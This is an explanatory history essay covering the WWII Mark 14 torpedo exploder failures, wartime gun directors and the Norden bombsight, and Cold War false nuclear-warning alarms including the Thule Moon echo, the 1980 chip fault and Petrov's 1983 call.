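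After August 1942, captains corrected the depth, so torpedoes ran nearer the surface. There they could enter the ship's magnetic field before reaching the hull, and some exploded as much as 15 metres short. Submariners thought about 10% of their torpedoes exploded too early, while the Bureau, working from combat reports, put the figure at no more than 2%. The reports were poor evidence because an early explosion seen through a periscope can look exactly like a hit.

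In the spring of 1943, the Bureau responded by proposing that torpedoes run 640 metres instead of 410 before arming, and it listed conditions under which the exploder would work better. King refused the longer distance. On 24 June, Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to disconnect the magnetic part of the exploder. The Bureau's history dates the order a month later. According to another article for the Naval Submarine League, when the Bureau asked why, Nimitz replied that the exploder was ineffective and that captains could not choose the conditions it required.

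Nimitz's order did not cover the submarines under Rear Admiral Ralph Christie in the Southwest Pacific. Christie had worked on torpedo design and feared that the navy would abandon the magnetic exploder for good. His submarines kept using it for at least another five months.

### The *Tinosa* and the dropped warheads

With the magnetic part switched off, torpedoes had to explode on contact. On 24 July 1943, west of Truk, USS *Tinosa* attacked *Tonan Maru No. 3*, a Japanese tanker of more than 19,000 tons. Two torpedoes exploded and stopped it. Lieutenant Commander Dan Daspit could then choose his position, and he fired repeatedly at the tanker's side. He saw splashes where these torpedoes struck, but none exploded. The eleventh hit the hull, turned and jumped out of the water. "I find it hard to convince myself that I saw this," he wrote in the patrol report, which the Submarine Force Museum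 quotes.

Daspit fired 15 torpedoes in all and kept one for inspection, and the tanker reached Truk. The Bureau's history reports he claimed 12 hits, while *Allied Warships*, a page on uboat.net, lists 10, of which 8 failed to explode.

Inspectors at Pearl Harbor found nothing wrong with the torpedo he had brought back. Lockwood, who by now commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, had live torpedoes fired at an underwater cliff on the Hawaiian island of Kahoolawe. His men fired two or three (accounts differ), and one failed to explode. They recovered it and took it apart, which was dangerous, and found that the firing pin had started to move but had not struck the primer hard enough to set it off.

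The firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path. In a square hit, the torpedo stopped so suddenly that the shock bent the pin's guides and pressed the pin against them. The mechanism had worked at 33.5 knots, but the force of impact grows with the square of the speed, and at 46.3 knots it was nearly twice as great. A glancing hit was gentler, which is why *Tinosa*'s first two hits exploded. Daspit's later shots failed because he had lined them up to hit squarely, as captains were taught to do.

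To confirm this, Lockwood's men fitted exploders to ten dummy warheads and dropped them from a height onto a steel plate. Seven failed. The Naval Submarine League's article gives the height as 90 feet (27.4 metres), while the Bureau's history gives 900. The speed at which a falling object lands, ignoring air resistance, shows which is more likely:

- From 27.4 metres: √(2 × 9.81 × 27.4) = 23.2 metres per second, or 45 knots
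- From 274 metres: √(2 × 9.81 × 274) = 73.3 metres per second, or about 143 knots

A drop from 90 feet reproduces the torpedo's own speed almost exactly, so 900 is probably a slip.

The Bureau meanwhile fired torpedoes at armour plate in Chesapeake Bay and found the same fault. The submariners' workshops made a lighter pin from aluminium alloy, and the Bureau adopted this pin along with a stronger spring. On 30 September 1943, USS *Barb* left Pearl Harbor with 20 modified torpedoes.

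### Why the Bureau blamed the crews

The Bureau had some evidence for its position. A mid-1943 report from the Pearl Harbor submarine command listed more than 1,800 torpedoes fired, over 600 hits and only nine failed contact exploders. Some captains hit with more than 60% of their shots and others with under 10%, using the same equipment in the same waters, which suggested a difference in skill. Captains also made 40% of their attacks at periscope depth between 7 p.m. and 6 a.m., when it was hard to estimate a target's speed or see the result of a shot.

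But these figures could not show whether the captain or the torpedo was at fault when an attack failed. A dud that nobody heard strike was recorded as a miss, and an early explosion could be recorded as a hit. A captain who aimed for the recommended right-angle hit might also get more duds than one whose torpedoes struck at a slant. The navy's totals were inflated too. According to Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal*, submarines in the Pacific claimed to have sunk 211 ships with 1,442 torpedoes in 1942, but analysts who used Japanese records after the war reduced this to 109 ships. The navy believed it was using about 7 torpedoes for each ship sunk, when the true figure was about 13.

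More live tests would have exposed all three faults without anyone having to decide whom to believe. The navy avoided such tests before the war because money was short and a torpedo cost around $10,000, about as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine. At that price, the 800 torpedoes fired before the Albany tests had cost $8 million. By contrast, Bell Telephone Laboratories, one of the two developers of the Mark 24 homing torpedo, made 192 test runs in the water in about six months of 1942, before production began. In 1943, the Bureau's chief, Rear Admiral William Blandy, ruled that the navy would no longer adopt any torpedo device until it had passed tests as close as possible to battle conditions.

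His order did not restore the crews' trust. The Bureau had improved magnetic exploders ready by the autumn of 1943, but after two years of failures submariners would not use them, and by the following spring the Bureau had no way of testing them in service. Its staff had trusted the earlier exploder too much after only one or two shots. *A New Perspective* argues that the later models vindicate the Bureau. They may show that its engineers were capable, but they do not excuse the eight months it took to accept the depth error, which could be measured with just a fishing net.

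Germany had faced nearly the same problems in 1939–40. Milford lists faulty depth control, a poorly tested magnetic exploder, and a contact exploder that failed at certain angles. The German navy tried to adjust its magnetic exploder for latitude, then stopped using it. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, called the early testing methods "criminal", according to the Naval Submarine League. Grand Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, had four senior officers court-martialled. They were found guilty, but the trials could not improve the reports headquarters would receive about the next torpedo.

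### Counting explosions as hits

The next torpedo was the homing T5. U-boat captains had orders to dive as soon as they fired it, so they judged the result by ear. Underwater, they could mistake an exploding depth charge or a torpedo that had missed for a hit.

After the battle around convoys ONS 18 and ON 202 in September 1943, the captains' claims differed from the Allied losses as follows, according to Family Heritage's *The Last Hurrah of the Wolf Packs*:

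| | Claimed sunk | Actually lost |
|---|---|---|
| Escorts | 12 | 3, plus HMCS *Lagan*, towed to port but beyond repair |
| Merchant ships | 7 | 6 |

The claims for merchant ships were nearly right, but those for escorts, the T5's intended targets, were three or four times too high. This pattern fits honest reports from crews who could not see their targets. Captains who were simply boasting would probably have exaggerated both kinds of claim.

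Dönitz concluded from the claims that U-boats could again attack convoys successfully. But three U-boats had been lost, and within five days the Canadian navy had developed a towed noisemaker to draw the torpedoes away. This was the last major convoy battle on the northern Atlantic routes.

Whole-war figures for the T5 cover shots and hits but not captains' claims, so they cannot show how far headquarters was misled overall. German records show that the T5 hit once in six shots. If captains had overclaimed by a factor of three throughout the war, it would have seemed to hit once in two. Headquarters could not have discovered the error by questioning captains more closely, because they believed their own reports. It needed evidence from someone who had seen the target afterwards.

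American submariners had seen what happened to many of their torpedoes, but the Bureau still doubted them. Decades later, users' warnings about the Patriot missile system met a similar response. A user's report deserves more weight when the user could observe the failure. Daspit watched torpedoes strike a stationary ship in daylight, while a U-boat captain 60 metres down had to judge from a noise alone.

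### Torpedoes that came back

Some torpedo failures left few survivors to report them. On the night of 24 October 1944, USS *Tang* was on the surface in the Formosa Strait with two torpedoes left, both electric Mark 18s, which ran at about 29 knots and had no homing. The crew spent about an hour checking them. They pulled them partly out of the tubes, inspected the gyroscopes and confirmed that the steering moved freely. The first ran straight, but the second curved sharply to the left, leaping out of the water, and came back towards the submarine.

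Commander Richard O'Kane could see the torpedo's glowing wake through half of its turn. He called for emergency speed and put the rudder over, but this only moved the point of impact towards the stern. The torpedo struck about 20 seconds after it left the tube, according to the navy's damage report, *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)* (ibiblio), and nine men survived.

A torpedo arms only after running some distance, partly to protect the submarine that fired it. The Mark 18 armed after about 180 metres, or 12 seconds, and covered about 300 metres in 20 seconds. If it had used the Mark 6 exploder's arming distance of 410 metres, the one that hit *Tang* would have struck before it could explode. But a longer arming distance also rules out close attacks, and earlier that night *Tang* had fired at ships from 550 to 640 metres. The year before, when the argument was about early explosions, King had rejected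 the Bureau's proposal of 640 metres.

*Tang*'s crew had good reason to trust their torpedoes. Of the 24 they fired on that patrol, 22 hit enemy ships and one missed, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tang (SS 306)*. But neither that record nor a careful inspection could rule out a rare steering failure. Other torpedoes had circled without hitting the submarine that fired them, including one from USS *Tunny*, according to the Command's *Tunny I (SS-282)*.

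USS *Tullibee* had probably been lost in the same way on 26 March 1944, north of Palau. It fired two torpedoes at a transport in squally weather, and an explosion sank the submarine a minute or two later. Nobody saw the torpedo turn, and the evidence comes from one man, the gunner's mate C. W. Kuykendall, who had been on the bridge. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tullibee (SS 284)* records that he ruled out the escorts because their positions were known.

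The navy heard neither story at the time, because Kuykendall and O'Kane were in Japanese prison camps until the end of the war. It presumed *Tullibee* lost in May 1944, after the submarine failed to return, and about four months later *Tang* went to sea without the warning that Kuykendall could have given. O'Kane wrote his report in September 1945. When the navy compiled its account of *Tang*'s loss, the Bureau was still developing a device to stop circular runs, although an earlier exploder, the Mark 3, had included such protection.

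## How did machines take over the aiming of guns and bombs?

Unlike a homing torpedo, a shell or an ordinary bomb could not correct its course in flight, so whoever fired or dropped it had to calculate where the target would be when it arrived. Warships carried machines for this calculation by the 1910s. By 1944, machines on land could also follow an aircraft, point the guns at its future position and explode the shell beside it.

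### Predicting where the target will be

The basic rule is:

future position = present position + velocity × the shell's flight time

The projectile's flight time depends on the distance to the target's future position, which the gunner doesn't yet know. The solution is to guess a flight time, find where the target will be after that time, and use that position to improve the guess.

Suppose a V-1, the pilotless flying bomb that Germany launched at London in 1944, is 3,000 metres from a gun and crossing in front of it at 160 metres per second. The gun's shell averages 600 metres per second.

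- First pass: the shell needs 3,000 ÷ 600 = 5 seconds, in which the V-1 flies 160 × 5 = 800 metres.
- Second pass: that point is √(3,000² + 800²) = 3,105 metres from the gun. The shell needs 5.175 seconds, and the V-1 flies 828 metres.
- Third pass: the lead comes to 830 metres and hardly changes after that.

A gun aimed directly at the V-1 would miss by more than 800 metres, and one aimed using only the first pass would still miss by 30 metres, over three times the V-1's length.

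The rule assumes that the target keeps its speed and direction. If a pilot starts a moderate turn as the gun fires, accelerating sideways at 9.8 metres per second squared, the aircraft will be about 120 metres from the predicted point after 5 seconds. Computers in modern fighters make a related calculation before a missile launch.

### Mechanical computers at sea

Naval gunners were the first who had to predict where a target would be, because their shells flew for so long. At 15 kilometres, a shell might take 30 seconds to arrive. If the range was shrinking by 10 metres per second, gunners had to aim 300 metres short of the enemy ship's current position.

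Britain's Dreyer Table and the American Ford Rangekeeper, both in service by the end of the First World War, tracked the changing range mechanically. In a common arrangement, a ball rested on a disc that turned at constant speed. The ball drove a roller, which turned faster the closer the ball was to the disc's edge. If the crew set the ball's distance from the centre to match how fast the range was changing, the roller's total movement gave the change in range.

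The crew estimated the enemy's course and speed and compared the machine's range with what their optical rangefinders measured. When the two differed, they corrected the estimate. The machine could keep calculating a range when smoke hid the enemy, but that range would be wrong if the enemy had turned in the meantime.

Aircraft were faster and moved in three dimensions. One successful answer was a gunsight that calculated less. Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of control systems, describes the US Navy's Mark 14, of which factories made more than 85,000. The gunner kept the sight on the aircraft, and gyroscopes measured how fast the sight was turning and shifted the aiming mark ahead of the target. The gunner judged the range by eye and dialled it in, which was crude, but the error mattered less as the aircraft came closer.

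### The M-9 director

Heavy anti-aircraft guns fired at longer ranges and needed a better prediction. They got it from a separate computer, which Americans called a director and the British a predictor. In the American M-9, developed by Bell Telephone Laboratories, voltages did the work that gears and shafts had done in earlier models:

1. Radar or telescopes supplied the target's bearing, elevation and distance.
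2. The M-9 converted these into a position on two horizontal axes and a height.
3. It measured how fast each was changing, multiplied by the shell's flight time and added the result to the present position.
4. It used the new position to correct the flight time, and fed this back into the third step.
5. It converted the final position into angles for the guns and a time setting for the fuze.

The weak point was measuring the target's velocity. If an operator's hand jerked and the measured position jumped by 10 metres in a second, the M-9 added 10 metres per second to the velocity, which moved the aim by 50 metres over a shell's 5-second flight. Averaging over a longer period removed some of the jitter but made the velocity out of date.

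The Army ordered 200 directors in November 1941, before the prototype's official trials. In those trials, the prototype did about as well as the mechanical directors, or slightly worse. Government scientists wanted improvements before full production, and Bell spent the spring of 1942 improving the averaging. Bell also designed a successor that compared the present position with one stored earlier. Over ten seconds, the same 10-metre jump would add an error of only 1 metre per second. In tests, the new model was about twice as accurate, but the M-9 was already in production and the Army never adopted its successor.

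The scientists' Dynamic Tester turned the director's input wheels to follow an imaginary flight path, then compared the output with an answer calculated separately. The answer therefore didn't share the director's errors, which avoided the mistake the Navy had made with its torpedo depth recorder. But the tester imitated a perfect operator, so it left out the mistakes of real operators, which were one of the main sources of error.

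In 1944 the M-9 worked with three other devices:

| Device | What it replaced | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| SCR-584 radar, with automatic following | Operators turning wheels to keep the radar on the target | Found and chose the target, and followed by hand when automatic following failed |
| M-9 electrical director | Mechanical directors | Chose between radar and telescope data |
| Power-driven guns | Crews turning the gun by hand to match a pointer | Loaded, and decided when to open fire |
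| Proximity fuze | Fuzes set to explode after a calculated time | Loaded the shell |

The radar followed a target much as a homing torpedo did. Its beam swept in a small circle, and if the echo was stronger on one side, motors turned the dish that way. The proximity fuze, a small radio set inside the shell, exploded the shell near the target. If a shell flying at 600 metres per second had an ordinary time fuze, an error of a tenth of a second put the burst 60 metres from the right place.

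General Frederick Pile, who commanded Britain's anti-aircraft guns, reported in The London Gazette (1947) that early automatic fuze-setters increased a gun's rate of fire by about 50%, and later ones by over 250%. Crews kept using them as rapid loaders after the proximity fuze removed the need to set fuzes.

### The human tracker

Before automatic tracking, the person at the telescope or radar display was part of the director. He saw a gap between the crosshair and the target and turned a wheel to close it. A servo, a motor that turns until its position matches a signal, corrects errors in the same way. Mindell takes his title from George Philbrick, a member of the wartime fire-control committee, who wrote that in such tasks "the alignment error serves as datum for its own annihilation".

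Engineers disagreed about whether to remove the human tracker. Ivan Getting, a physicist who had worked on the SCR-584, told the US Navy in 1945 that people guessed wrongly, reacted slowly and lost their judgement under fire. He wanted a radar and computer designed as one system. This idea led to later shipboard guns that can track and fire automatically.

A team of Army officers and Bell engineers who visited gun batteries in the summer of 1944 reported that the radar operators sat in a trailer and the telescope operators outside, and the crew had to decide whose data to use. People also had to track by hand when a target was so low that ground echoes interfered with the radar, or when two targets flew close together. Bell's engineers had a reason to criticise a rival laboratory's radar, but Mindell largely agrees with them. He attributes much of the trouble to how different organisations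 had designed the parts, rather than to the limits of the crews.

### The guns against the V-1

The guns did badly in the first weeks of the V-1 attack, even though the V-1 had no pilot and flew straight, which should have made it an ideal target for a predictor. Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, gave the reasons in The London Gazette (1948). The Air Ministry had estimated that V-1s would fly at about 2,000 metres, but they came over at 600 to 900 metres. At that height they were above the best range of the light guns, and they crossed the heavy gunners' view too quickly for a crew to use the radar and predictor and then turn the gun by hand.

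New equipment began to arrive in late June, including SCR-584s, better predictors and electrically driven guns. On 13 July, Hill ordered the guns to move from the North Downs, south-east of London, to the coast, and the heavy guns were in action there by dawn on the 17th. The official totals in ibiblio's *The Flying-Bomb Offensive* show the change, with shares of the observed V-1s in brackets:

| | 12 June–15 July | 16 July–5 September |
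|---|---|---|
| Observed by the defences | 2,934 | 3,791 |
| Destroyed by guns | 261 (9%) | 1,198 (32%) |
| Destroyed by fighters | 924 (32%) | 847 (22%) |
| Destroyed by balloon cables | 55 (2%) | 176 (5%) |
| Reached London | 1,270 (43%) | 1,070 (28%) |

Alexander's *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'* gives a more dramatic rise in the guns' success rate, from 10% before the move to 17, 24, 27, 40, 55, 60 and 74% in the weeks after it. According to a wartime newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, the 17% and 74% were shares of the V-1s that entered the gun belt. Fighters over the sea had already shot some down before they got there, so the 74% is not a share of the whole attack.

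The effect of moving the guns to the coast cannot be fully separated from that of the machines, because the move made some of the machines usable. Proximity-fuzed shells were too dangerous to fire over towns and villages, but on the coast they fell into the sea. The radars also picked up fewer echoes from the ground, and the gunners no longer had to hold their fire while a fighter chased a V-1 through their area.

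The timing still gives a rough idea. In the first week on the coast, the success rate rose by 7 percentage points, even though the gunners were still settling in. Over the next six weeks, the rate more than quadrupled while the guns stayed on the coast, so a better position cannot by itself explain the second rise. During those weeks, crews received more of the new equipment and learned to use it, and American engineers travelled from battery to battery to adjust the radars and train the crews.

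A wartime analysis that Alexander cites estimated that the proximity fuze made shells seven times more lethal to V-1s than the fuze it replaced. In service, the number of rounds the fixed heavy guns needed to destroy each V-1 fell from about 600 to between 100 and 150. The new fuzes and radars together therefore brought only a four- to sixfold improvement, so either the estimate for the fuze was too high or the crews often fired shells with other fuzes.

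The move cut the fighters' area in two, and at first the defences did worse than in the week before, with 204 of 473 V-1s reaching London in the first six days. Hill had not asked the Air Ministry for permission, and it told him that he would be personally responsible for the outcome. By 28 August the move was clearly working. Of the 97 V-1s that approached that day, guns destroyed 65, fighters 23 and balloons 2, and four reached London.

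Giving guns and fighters separate areas also reduced friendly fire. On the Downs, pilots could follow a V-1 into the gun belt, and gunners concentrating on the V-1 sometimes shot at the fighter. On the coast, Hill's orders kept fighters above about 1,500 metres over the gun belt, so gunners seldom had to distinguish fighters from V-1s in a few seconds.

### The Norden bombsight

A bomb keeps most of the aircraft's forward speed as it falls, so the crew must release it well before the target. Ignoring air resistance, a bomb dropped from 7,000 metres takes √(2 × 7,000 ÷ 9.81) = 37.8 seconds to land. At a ground speed of 100 metres per second, the release point is 3,780 metres short of the target. An error of 2 metres per second in ground speed moves the impact by about 76 metres.

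The American Norden bombsight measured an aircraft's speed over the ground during the approach. The bombardier entered the aircraft's height and airspeed and figures for the type of bomb, then looked through a telescope and adjusted two sets of knobs until the crosshairs stayed on the target. One set controlled how fast the telescope tilted, and the sight used that rate to calculate the ground speed and the release angle. The other set corrected for sideways drift and turned the aircraft through the autopilot. When the telescope reached the release angle, the sight dropped the bombs.

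Like the early gun directors, the bombsight depended on a human tracker, the bombardier, who had to see the target and keep the crosshairs on it. The sight also could not measure the different winds that a bomb would fall through.

Publicity for the Norden bombsight claimed it could put a bomb in a pickle barrel from 6,000 metres. Practice results were good but much less precise. In 1940 the average Army bombardier missed by about 120 metres from 4,600 metres. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the official postwar study, only about 20% of bombs aimed at precision targets over Europe fell within 300 metres of the aiming point.

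The higher altitude explains only part of the gap. If errors grow in proportion to height, a typical miss from 7,000 metres would be about 180 metres. With the usual bell-shaped scatter, roughly 85% of bombs would then land within 300 metres.

Much of the remaining difference came from conditions that the practice ranges lacked. Cloud often covered the target, forcing crews to aim by radar, which was far less accurate. Smoke from German generators or from earlier bombs could hide the aiming point even on a clear day. The bombers also had to fly straight and level for the final approach, because dodging spoiled the bombardier's aim, and this gave German gunners the steady target that their own predictors needed.

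Bombers flew in formations to defend themselves against fighters, and crews commonly released their bombs when they saw the leader's bombs fall. A mistake by the lead bombardier could therefore put the whole formation's bombs in the wrong place. Even when the leader aimed perfectly, the bombs scattered over an area as wide as the formation, often several hundred metres. Flight (1945) pictured the same practice with Lightning fighters, in which a modified Lightning with a Norden sight and a bomb aimer in its nose led each formation.

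The Bombing Survey's best monthly figure was 70%, in February 1945. The basic sight had changed little, so better-trained lead crews and weaker German defences must explain much of the improvement. The Norden could be accurate when a bombardier had a clear view and a steady approach. Its promoters oversold it by assuming that formations under fire would match the results from practice ranges.

The Army had no better evidence for the M-9 when it ordered 200 in 1941. Its reliance on the director proved justified against the V-1 partly because the M-9 assumed that targets flew straight at a constant height, and the V-1 could not fly any other way. Mindell notes that bomber pilots quickly learned to avoid flying like that. Hill could also count the V-1s that got through each day and see within weeks whether his new arrangement was working.

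Before they had combat evidence comparable to their practice scores, American planners expected precision bombing to destroy individual factories. Those scores, adjusted for height, implied that they would have to drop about 60 bombs to put 50 within 300 metres of an aiming point. At the rate the Survey found, they had to drop 250, which required a larger force.

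## What did people do when warning computers reported attacks that were not happening?

Radar and computers helped British guns shoot down V-1s in 1944, and commanders could count the results every day. From 1960, the United States relied on radar and computers to warn of a Soviet nuclear attack. That attack never came, so the people running the system had to learn about its faults from tests, exercises and false alarms.

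### From the sensor to the president

According to Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history of the first missile-warning radars, a Soviet missile would have taken 33 to 46 minutes to reach the United States. The Air Force wanted at least 15 minutes' warning so that its bombers could take off before missiles hit their bases. No lookout could see a missile over the Arctic, and nobody could have worked out its path by hand in time. Computers used the radar's measurements to predict where the missile would land, to within 300 miles (480 kilometres).

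Missiles from submarines near the coast left even less time. In October 1979, Colonel William Odom, a military aide at the White House, received a false report of one such missile. He told Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, that the report had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

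By then, a warning passed through several stages, which two US senators described in an official review. According to Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the sequence was:

1. A satellite detects the heat of the missile's motor shortly after launch.
2. Radars on the ground detect the missile itself some minutes later.
3. Computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command in Colorado, analyse the data. They send the results to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, to the Pentagon, and to the Pentagon's reserve command post.
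4. Duty officers at the four posts confer, and NORAD's commander judges whether there is a threat.
5. If he thinks there may be, more senior officers join them. If the threat persists, so does the president.

The satellites and the Pave Paws radar, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, also sent their data directly to all four posts. The other radars reported only to NORAD.

Other sources of heat can resemble a launch, and the satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a real one. As with the imaginary battery's detector, most alarms about such a rare threat were bound to be false. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences held from January 1979 to June 1980:

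| Conference | Who took part | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers as well | 4 |
| Missile attack | The president as well | 0 |

Officers therefore had to assess a possible threat about twice a week. NORAD spokesmen thought its computers and communications equipment also generated false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept a record of these errors before June 1980.

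### Moonrise over Thule

The first radar site, at Thule in Greenland, began operating on 1 October 1960. Four days later, it detected the Moon and reported it as objects coming over the horizon, which raised the alarm at NORAD to level five, the highest.

The radar's designers expected it to detect missiles up to about 4,600 kilometres away, and an echo from that distance takes 0.03 seconds to return. The Moon's echo took 2.6 seconds, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*. This kind of radar measures an echo's delay from its latest pulse, so an echo that arrives many pulses late can look as if it came from something much closer.

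NORAD had no second sensor to check the alarm against. The site in Alaska was a year from opening, and Thule's own tracking radar, which was meant to reduce false alarms, wasn't finished until July 1961 because money was short. But Ray records that the alarm came without any predictions of where missiles would land, so NORAD's staff treated it as false. The echoes also took 20 minutes to pass from the radar's lower beam to its upper one, whereas a missile would have crossed the gap much faster.

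Accounts of the mood that day differ. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, repeats the popular version, in which the system reported an attack with 99.9% certainty, but notes that some sources describe calm and others panic. *Time* reported that bombers waited on runways while Brainerd Holmes, an engineer on the project, recognised the Moon from a description over the telephone. Ray was writing for the Air Force and *Time* was celebrating Holmes, so both had reasons to tell the story as they did. Both could be partly right, since NORAD could have rejected the alarm before anyone had explained it.

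Engineers then stopped echoes from the Moon from reaching the computer. In 1957 the Air Force had required protection against false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere, but the designers had not expected the Moon to cause them. Vehicles and test equipment near the antennas caused the next false alarms, and satellites later caused more.

### An exercise on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack. Simulated data from a test had entered the live warning computers, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this account a distortion, because the test software's data had reached the regular display in a way NORAD could never reproduce.

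The same picture appeared at SAC and the Pentagon, but this did not confirm an attack because all the screens showed data from NORAD's computers. Officers dismissed the warning when they found that the sensors had detected no launches. By then, ten fighters had taken off, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war had left without him. *Machine Failing*, an article on military software accidents, says that the United States "initiated retaliation measures". This overstates the response, because the fighters were interceptors and the command aircraft took off as a precaution.

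The best-known story about this alarm comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, who heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski to report 250 missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski was going to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The story may combine more than one alarm, because Odom had taken an early-morning call about a submarine missile five weeks before.

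The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Afterwards, NORAD moved its software testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million.

### Twos in place of zeros

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers called NORAD, where nobody saw any sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to start their engines, because his instructions required it after any indication of an attack. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's display began to show submarine-launched ones.

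NORAD checked its communication lines by sending a constant stream of filler messages. They had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip in the equipment that assembled them changed some of the zeros to 2s, at random and differently for each command post, so 000 could become 002 or 200. NORAD's staff had no display of what they were sending, so their own screens looked normal.

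Hart and Goldwater found that within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were receiving different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference also set off precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

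To find the fault, NORAD reran its live system in the same configuration. On the afternoon of 6 June the system again showed false missiles, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. GAO counts this as a fifth threat assessment conference. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, says officers did not escalate to such a conference, which supports the senators' count of four. A similar but smaller false alarm had occurred on 28 May, according to *3/6 June False Indications*, a Pentagon talking paper.

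Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told Carter that NORAD could not get the 46-cent chip to fail again in tests, although a contractor's analysis later confirmed that it had caused the false warnings. NORAD changed the messages it used to test its communication lines so that they no longer resembled attack warnings, and gave its staff a display of outgoing messages.

### Petrov's telephone call

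In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of Serpukhov-15, a bunker that received data from Soviet warning satellites. The satellites reported five American missiles (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). Petrov had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and no radar had confirmed these five. He telephoned his superiors and told them the alarm was false. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off clouds looked like the heat of missile motors.

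The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. The popular account credits him with saving the world. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, an article prompted by a false report about a Chinese ship, Keating (2026) presents him as the person people imagine when they ask for a "human in the loop". Keating also writes, incorrectly, that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors.

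Petrov could not have launched anything himself. According to the PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), the main warning centre had to compare a satellite alarm with other sensors, including ground radars, before it informed the country's leaders. The article also quotes Vasily Lata, a retired Russian lieutenant general, as saying that the satellite system was still on trial. The article is hostile to Petrov and emphasizes inconsistencies in his interviews, but its description of the procedure does not depend on whether he was a reliable witness.

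Other specialists on the Soviet forces go further and argue that the General Staff might have issued a preliminary command to make the forces ready, but would not have launched missiles until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. They reason that at least three higher command centres would have assessed the alarm, and that Soviet strategy was to survive an attack and then retaliate.

Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had heard of an attack and had only minutes to decide. The known procedures are evidence against his view, but we cannot tell from them what frightened leaders would have done, and Petrov did not know this either when he made the call.

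### What it took to catch the errors

A second sensor is a useful check if the same fault cannot affect both. Satellites detect heat and radars detect solid objects, so sunlight that causes a false alarm in a satellite should not cause one in a radar. In June 1980, SAC and the Pentagon could compare NORAD's messages with data directly from the sensors, except for radars that reported only to NORAD. According to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, the command posts kept a secure telephone line open after the first June alarm so that people could overrule false computer data.

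Checking with radar takes time, because radar cannot detect a missile until it has risen above the horizon. A country that plans to fire its own missiles before the enemy's arrive has less time to wait for confirmation. The United States added this option to its war plans in the late 1970s. Odom opposed it in 1979 because the warning systems were "just not good enough", according to a memo published by the National Security Archive.

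SAC's duty controller had been required to alert the crews without waiting for better evidence. His instructions were defensible because crews could easily shut their engines down again, while bombers that waited too long might never take off. After June 1980, SAC told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. Hart and Goldwater also wanted to keep the officers who judged whether an attack was under way separate from those who would respond to it.

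Petrov had less formal authority to question the alarm. According to the PIR Center, his duty was to report it, and the main centre was responsible for analysing it. The satellites' designers were proud that a computer made the assessment instead of a person. But he knew what a real attack should look like, and he had reason to doubt the system because it was new.

Doubting the computers could also be dangerous. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers decided that the June data were false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. An officer who had learned to distrust his display might have used the few minutes before a submarine's missiles landed to look for a computer fault.

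### How much was luck?

The two senators concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because trained people had recognised the error and prevented any irrevocable step. But GAO said in its 1981 review that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". One danger was that Soviet officers might detect the American precautions and begin their own. When reporters asked about this, a US defence official could only say he hoped that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

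The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same faults could have had worse results during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Such a test had taken place in March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that a Soviet exercise launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and that the possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the chip had failed that night, the sensors would have been detecting real missiles, and the officers would have lost their best reason for rejecting the alarm.

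They were also lucky that the failed chip produced nonsense that differed from post to post. The exercise data of November 1979 was meant to resemble an attack and appeared on several posts' screens at once, so the main evidence against it was that the sensors had detected no attack. Petrov judged his alarm correctly even though it came at a tense time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. But one of his reasons for doubt was that the satellites had reported only five missiles, and a fault that produced 500 would have removed that reason.

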